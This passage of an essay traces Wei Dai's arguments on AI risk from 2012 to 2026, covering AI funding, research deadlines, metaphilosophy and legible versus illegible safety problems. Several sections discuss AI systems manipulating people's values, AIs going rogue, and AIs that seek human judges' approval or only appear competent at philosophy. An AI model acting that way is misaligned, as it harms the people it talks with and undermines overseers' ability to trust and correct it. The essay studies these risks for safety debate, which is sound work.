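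The weak point is the assumption that one success is enough. A team that learns how to build a Friendly AI removes the danger only if its AI arrives first and restrains the others, or if every other team adopts the solution. The first possibility is realistic under FOOM, where one AI quickly outgrows its rivals. If many projects advance at about the same speed, safe AI needs widespread cooperation, as peace does.

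In the earlier thread, Armstrong wanted the first AGIs to be oracles. Dai asked what good that would do if unfriendly AIs followed immediately, since once the knowledge spread, somebody would fail to contain an oracle or would deliberately turn one into an agent. Armstrong hoped for a period in which people could see that superintelligence was possible and might take safety seriously. That hope may be reasonable, but it depends on persuading a great many people.

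So leverage gives people a reason to work on FOOM only if they already think FOOM is fairly likely. They can sensibly focus on the future in which their work would matter most, but the leverage of that work is not evidence that other futures are improbable.

### Replies to the cult remark

Dai asked whether any doomsday cults are unsure how the end will come. Shulman answered that some groups probably are, and that they read every news item as a possible sign. Another commenter answered that plenty of cults claim they will solve all the world's problems, and that accepting a division of labour is "un-cult-like". On this view, the institute existed to reduce AI risk, and each of the other risks needed its own dedicated group. This is a good defence of the institute but a weaker one of LessWrong, which was a blog for general discussion.

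A more hostile commenter argued that worrying about a meteorite is astronomy when astronomers do it, but a doomsday cult when other people worry more than the astronomers do. Concern about AI would pass this test more easily now than in 2012, since Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, chairs the international report on AI's risks.

### Where the money goes now

Shulman's argument from neglect was strong in 2012. A commenter compared the institute's 2010 budget with total American charitable giving that year, which was about $291 billion. The budget was equal to one dollar for every $580,000 given.

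Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, now spends far more. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments for AI safety and for biosecurity, which addresses another danger on Dai's list.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
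| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

This funder committed about five and a half times as much to AI as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. The gap is wider at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86 percent of the fund's roughly $34 million went to AI and 7 percent to biological risks. Across the field, the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, though many are estimates and some overlap.

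AI is no longer the neglected cause among these donors. But Shulman also counted government spending, and these figures exclude public spending on health and biodefence, so they do not overturn his comparison for the world as a whole. They do mean that a donor who wants to fill a funding gap has less reason to concentrate on AI.

The shortage may also have moved from money to people who can spend it well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. A commenter was puzzled, since he could name five organizations that would each make good use of another $10 million. A reply suggested that some of them might be waiting for a review or fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for returns.

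Muehlhauser, whose title Dai criticized in 2012, now helps choose Coefficient Giving's AI grants. The funders that Manifund profiles support work on power concentration, cooperation between advanced AI systems and nuclear weapons policy, but none lists uploads as a subject. Under Shulman's test, this neglect justifies funding work on the Malthusian scenario and the upload singleton only if the danger is also large, and uploads matter less if advanced AI is developed first. According to the recruiting post, many employees of the leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over all of AI research and development within a year or two.

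## Losing a good future without a sudden disaster

Shulman and his critics mostly compared dangers by how likely they were and how much they would destroy. A future can also go wrong without any single disaster, and Dai turned to that possibility in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, published on 12 April 2012, the day after his first post. He objected to the word "risk" because to him it suggested a small chance of something bad suddenly happening, as in an astronomical disaster. AI researchers who think of the danger that way can tell themselves that their work is fine as long as it probably won't destroy the Earth soon. Dai opened with Stuart Armstrong's parody of such a researcher, who finds the subject fascinating, is sure that his own work could never produce a superintelligence, and carries on.

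Dai thought the real problem was how to "build or become" a superintelligence that shares human values. He thought this was very difficult and had a deadline, because somebody might create a superintelligence with other values first. He therefore argued that progress is bad if it brings the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem, even if it never hurts anybody directly. He found "slow steady progress towards losing the future" just as worrying as a sudden catastrophe.

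### A deadline that moves

Research that harms no one directly could still do damage by bringing superintelligence closer. Suppose, for illustration, that people need 40 more years to solve the problem of values and that superintelligence is 50 years away, which leaves a margin of ten years. If the techniques behind better speech recognition bring superintelligence forward by 15 years, it arrives five years before the solution. Another discovery might bring superintelligence forward by three years but also save five years of work on values, which would add two years to the margin. So this is an argument only against research that uses up more time than it saves, and nobody can work out either amount for a particular piece of research.

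Dai thought that this way of putting the problem made several popular debates largely beside the point, including whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how sure anyone can be that an unfriendly AI would destroy civilization. Someone who denies that the problem is important, he wrote, has to defend one of three other positions:

- No superintelligence is possible, not even a modest one.
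- The future will turn out close to the best possible if everyone pushes ahead with their own research and ignores the big picture.
- People don't really care much about the far future and distant strangers, and should pursue AI for its immediate benefits.

A commenter called this a false dilemma, since someone might think that superintelligence can't arise quickly, or that people will make themselves smarter before they solve AI. Dai replied that he had not meant the list to be complete, and that anyone who expects human enhancement to come first should consider how to do it safely. Another participant added that nothing guarantees people's values will survive a slow change into something smarter. That is a good reply because the deadline applies to every route to superintelligence.

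The list also leaves out a critic who expects a very good future, but one far short of the best possible. One commenter said that Dai's framing works only for people who refuse to settle for "good enough" when they could do better, and who think the default outcome is much worse than what they could get. The commenter preferred to argue from the danger of an AI indifferent to humans. Dai agreed that his version depended on these assumptions, though he thought it might appeal to AI researchers who are "really taken with the notion of optimality". For anyone who did not find the default outcome obviously poor, he suggested starting with the Malthusian scenario, because a world of uploads working for subsistence wages is bad even to someone who doesn't care about perfection. It is much harder to persuade someone who would settle for a good future that the comfortable upload singleton is a loss.

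A different objection came from a commenter who did not see how anybody could make AI safe while knowing almost nothing about it, just as nobody could have designed secure online banking before the internet. If that is right, most of the 40 years of work in the example can't begin until AI is advanced, so delaying AI today gains little. Slowing it down later, when people have something to study, would still help.

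### What a researcher could do about it

Another commenter asked what an AI researcher convinced by the argument should do. He is unlikely to quit his field. He can't easily tell in advance which topics will speed AI up, and the field rewards impressive demonstrations, so avoiding them will leave him in a less prestigious job with less influence over the next generation.

Dai answered that he and his allies could persuade more researchers to lend the argument credibility, take it to funding agencies and policymakers, steer the most promising people into other careers, or hire them to work in secret. The commenter pointed out that none of this lets a researcher act on his new beliefs without wrecking his career. Dai admitted that he had missed the point and said the problem was hard. Someone else thought that asking people to give up a technology would have about zero effect, and would look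 hypocritical coming from a group that meant to develop it.

Dai also had no answer when a commenter asked what counts as AI progress. He could find no natural Schelling point, a line people would settle on without negotiating. The argument also applies to computer hardware, so anyone he criticized could ask why he had singled them out. The lack of a clear line is a serious problem for a ban, but it matters less to a funder choosing between two projects, who only has to judge which is more likely to shorten the time available.

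Dai applied the argument to himself by turning down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory, which he had invented, although he would have liked to see his name in print. He expected only to slow AI progress a little. In the September 2013 exchange with Muehlhauser, he worried that MIRI's mathematical work would attract people who cared only about the technical puzzles. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that trying to build a Friendly AI was too dangerous. Muehlhauser accepted the point and proposed discussing it in person with Yudkowsky.

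That exchange also contains Dai's clearest forecast. He gave roughly even odds to Yudkowsky's fast, local FOOM and to the slower, more distributed growth that Hanson expected. He thought a FOOM would probably produce an unfriendly AI, and that Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be to build a friendly one. If growth was slower, he accepted Hanson's prediction of competitive evolution, in which rivals burn through the resources of space, but he thought this would be terrible, while Hanson thought it would be acceptable. Dai's pessimism about the slower scenario therefore rested on a disagreement about values, which better forecasts of AI progress could not settle.

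### Arguing people out of their values

In the comments on *Against "AI Risk"*, Dai had already described one way to lose the future gradually. A commenter who disagreed with him said he could build a program that proves theorems far better than any human and never does anything in the real world. Dai replied that someone else might use its design to build one that acts in the real world. The commenter then predicted that people would have powerful problem-solving tools with no will of their own, and that an AI with a will would have no advantage over people with such tools.

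Dai answered with the persuasion argument, that a superintelligent AI could talk people out of their own goals. While writing it, he noticed that a human with the right tools could do the same. This strengthened his case, because even a tool with no will of its own is dangerous if its user wants to manipulate people.

The opponent suggested having the tool list equally convincing counterarguments. Dai asked what "equally convincing" meant, and whether each counterargument would exactly cancel the original's effect on the reader. If so, the tool would block good arguments along with bad ones. To let the good ones through, it would have to distinguish sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, and Dai thought anyone who could build that had "pretty much already solved the FAI problem". The opponent had in mind something simpler, such as software that warns you that no study supports a pill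 advertised to take off ten pounds in a day. That would work for the pill because software can look up studies, but it can't look up whether a moral argument is sound.

In a 2018 post about two neglected problems in human–AI safety, Dai distinguished accidental damage to human values from deliberate manipulation of them. He noted that a machine learning system that performs well on familiar inputs can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, or on "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to fool it. He saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI that is trying to help might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up. It might also offer them pleasures they can't resist, or mislead them with a bad moral argument when they ask for one.

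In the deliberate case, people use their own AIs to change other people's values for their own benefit. Dai thought attackers had an advantage, because an AI can learn to manipulate by checking whether the target behaves as the attacker wants. A defending AI has no such simple test for telling manipulation from useful discussion.

One reader thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction. He suggested Nazism and cults as examples of people already exploiting this weakness in others. These are fair examples, but most people never join a cult, so they do not show how much worse an AI could make the weakness.

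### Why philosophy became the bottleneck

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) claimed that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and described five ways people might do so. They could solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into an AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, so that an AI can do philosophy on its own, or have the AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans. They could stop technological progress after AI arrives and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or they could build "corrigible" AIs, which accept correction from their users, and rely on enough users caring about philosophy to get the answers right eventually. Dai thought something would probably go wrong on any of these routes, given competition and poor coordination.

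The commenter Shmi objected that claiming there are only so many ways to succeed usually reflects a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed the ways he and others had thought of, and that if every plausible approach looks hard, that is some evidence of difficulty. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether merely adequate philosophy might produce a pretty good future. Dai admitted there was "a significant chance" of that, but did not want to rely on it when the aim is to minimize existential risk.

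Rohin Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, partly because it could help its users with metaphilosophy. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AIs that are bad at philosophy won't help much with it, and they will speed up technology in the meantime. He also expected companies to spend more on technical ability because that is what customers pay for. Shah suspected that AI might instead narrow the gap between philosophical and technical ability. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement there than in technology, but he called this intuition extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai's point about incentives is more concrete, but it only concerns what companies will do by default. A funder or government could pay for philosophical ability that the market neglects.

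The list that Dai and Kokotajlo maintained from 2019 puts these problems alongside more familiar ones. Dai wanted it to be complete enough that avoiding everything on it would mostly eliminate existential risk from AI. Besides AIs with the wrong goals, it includes AI that speeds up dangerous technology more than the wisdom to use it, mistakes about the nature of ethics, people locking in their current idea of the good too early, and a gradual loss of human influence. An entry from October 2020 covers persuasion tools that badly damage society's ability to work out what is true, a problem similar to the bad memes in the 2012 post but with AI spreading them.

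In a later exchange on LessWrong, a critic complained that Dai's account of philosophy would fit almost any kind of thinking, even choosing a chess move. He also asked what it would mean to "solve" metaphilosophy, and whether the idea made sense. He suggested that someone living a thousand years ago might have said that nothing mattered more than progress in "metatheology". He wanted a description of metaphilosophy clear enough that anyone who described metatheology equally well would notice that metatheology was useless.

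That is a good objection to metaphilosophy as a research programme, since researchers need some way to recognize progress. It is a weaker objection to the 2018 post. The critic said the post's section on deliberate manipulation made a lot of sense to him, though he thought Dai needed to do much more to show that the danger was existential. Dai himself has said that people lack a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is, but he takes this as a sign of how hard the problem is.

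### When safety research brings the deadline closer

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai extended the 2012 argument about deadlines to AI safety itself. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back an AI until someone solves it. If a problem is illegible, they may release the AI because they don't see the problem. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and Dai concluded that such work has low or even negative expected value.

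Suppose researchers need eight years to solve a legible problem, which leaders recognize, and ten to solve an illegible one, which they don't. Leaders release the AI once the legible problem is solved in year eight, two years too early. If more people join the legible project and finish it in five years, the release comes five years too early. If those people instead convince leaders that the illegible problem is real, the leaders wait until year ten. This is why Dai thought making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

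The argument depends on leaders waiting. A commenter doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders release AIs whatever the known problems, solving a legible problem makes the AI safer without bringing the release forward, and explaining illegible problems to them wouldn't delay the release.

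Dai also discussed a counterargument from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano argued that researchers may have to solve legible problems, such as controlling today's models, before they can solve less legible ones, such as controlling much more capable models. Dai asked whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A few days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he listed the problems he had raised over the years and admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about explaining them all to the people who matter. He hoped that future AI advisers might understand them, but this would require AIs that are good at philosophy.

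### Carlsmith's lower standard

Dai wrote the post on legibility after trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Dai about how much philosophy people must get right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argued that people need AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, not AIs whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the limit. He argued that an AI with strange motives could meet this standard, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use despite making mistakes no human would. He still thought it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people.

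Carlsmith (2026) argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy still matters because people use it to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and AIs will face many such cases. He divided the challenge into giving AIs the capability to do the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection and giving them the disposition to do it. He expected sufficiently advanced AIs to gain the capability by default, so disposition worried him more.

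Carlsmith agreed with Dai that a good future probably requires right answers about questions like consciousness and ethics. But he thought people needed only to take the next few steps well, not to know the whole path. People often get philosophical questions wrong and carry on, so a mistake is existential only if it sends them permanently down the wrong path, as in Dai's example of the upload singleton.

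Dai's and Carlsmith's views are closest on manipulation. Carlsmith's plan is to build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to help with the finer philosophical problems. He acknowledged that manipulation is a problem for this plan, because the AIs that help with the research may already be able to manipulate the researchers. To avoid doing so, the AIs might need a very human idea of manipulation and a human way of applying it to new cases. Dai raised the same difficulty in 2012 about a filter for arguments. It remains even if Carlsmith is right that most of an AI's values can be somewhat off.

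Carlsmith suggested training AIs on excellent examples of human philosophy, having people judge the results, and using AI to help with the judging. In his reply to the essay, Dai doubted that this would be enough, because human feedback is slow and expensive, and human judges are not safe when something far more intelligent is trying to win their approval. He also worried that an AI might seem competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of it. If people discovered this only after AIs had surpassed them at most other things, it would probably be too late to stop. He later saw one slim chance of avoiding this, which was that the AIs might realize they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause.

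Dai also pointed out that philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong. This counts against a more optimistic argument in *Can AI do philosophy?*, where Bentham's Bulldog thought that AIs could probably learn to do good philosophy. He reasoned partly that humans know things about philosophy, so an AI can presumably copy whatever lets them know it. But developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all, and Dai found neither acceptable. Carlsmith also noticed this problem and compared it to asking whose wishes an AI should follow. The comparison is fair, but it leaves the choice to whoever builds the AI.

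### Who took up the idea

LessWrong's record of links to Dai's posts gives a rough measure of who noticed them, though the counts include duplicates and links from Dai himself.

| Post | Links recorded | Years of the links |
|---|---|---|
| *Against "AI Risk"* (2012) | 3 | 2012–2013 |
| *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012) | 9 | 2012–2013 |
| *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) | 28 | 2019–2024 |
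| *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019) | 46 | 2019–2024 |
| *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) | 28 | 2025–2026 |

One of the three links to the first post comes from Dai's own follow-up, and the other two come from comments made in September 2013. The follow-up got a little more attention. Muehlhauser's published dialogue with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard links to it, and in 2013 a commenter preparing talks on AI risk asked Dai to help find a better way to present the subject. The later posts had a wider readership. Reviews of the field and a podcast episode with Christiano link to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Links don't show that anyone changed their mind, but the pattern suggests that Dai's broader view spread mainly through what he wrote from 2019 on.

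Dai also helped to define the small topic of human-AI safety. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, though only a stub, lists four of his posts first. In 2026 Fin Moorhouse interviewed him about metaphilosophy, AI persuasion and illegible problems for the podcast of the research group Forethought. Moorhouse had earlier written the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with the philosopher Will MacAskill. The interview shows that Forethought is now interested in Dai's questions, but it came after the paper, so it isn't evidence that Dai influenced the paper. There is also no clear sign that Carlsmith got his view of manipulation from Dai, who is not among the five people Carlsmith thanks in the 2026 essay.

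Dai published a list of problems in AI alignment that he hoped academic philosophers would work on. Six years later, a few had told him that the list was helpful or that they would think about working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete results.
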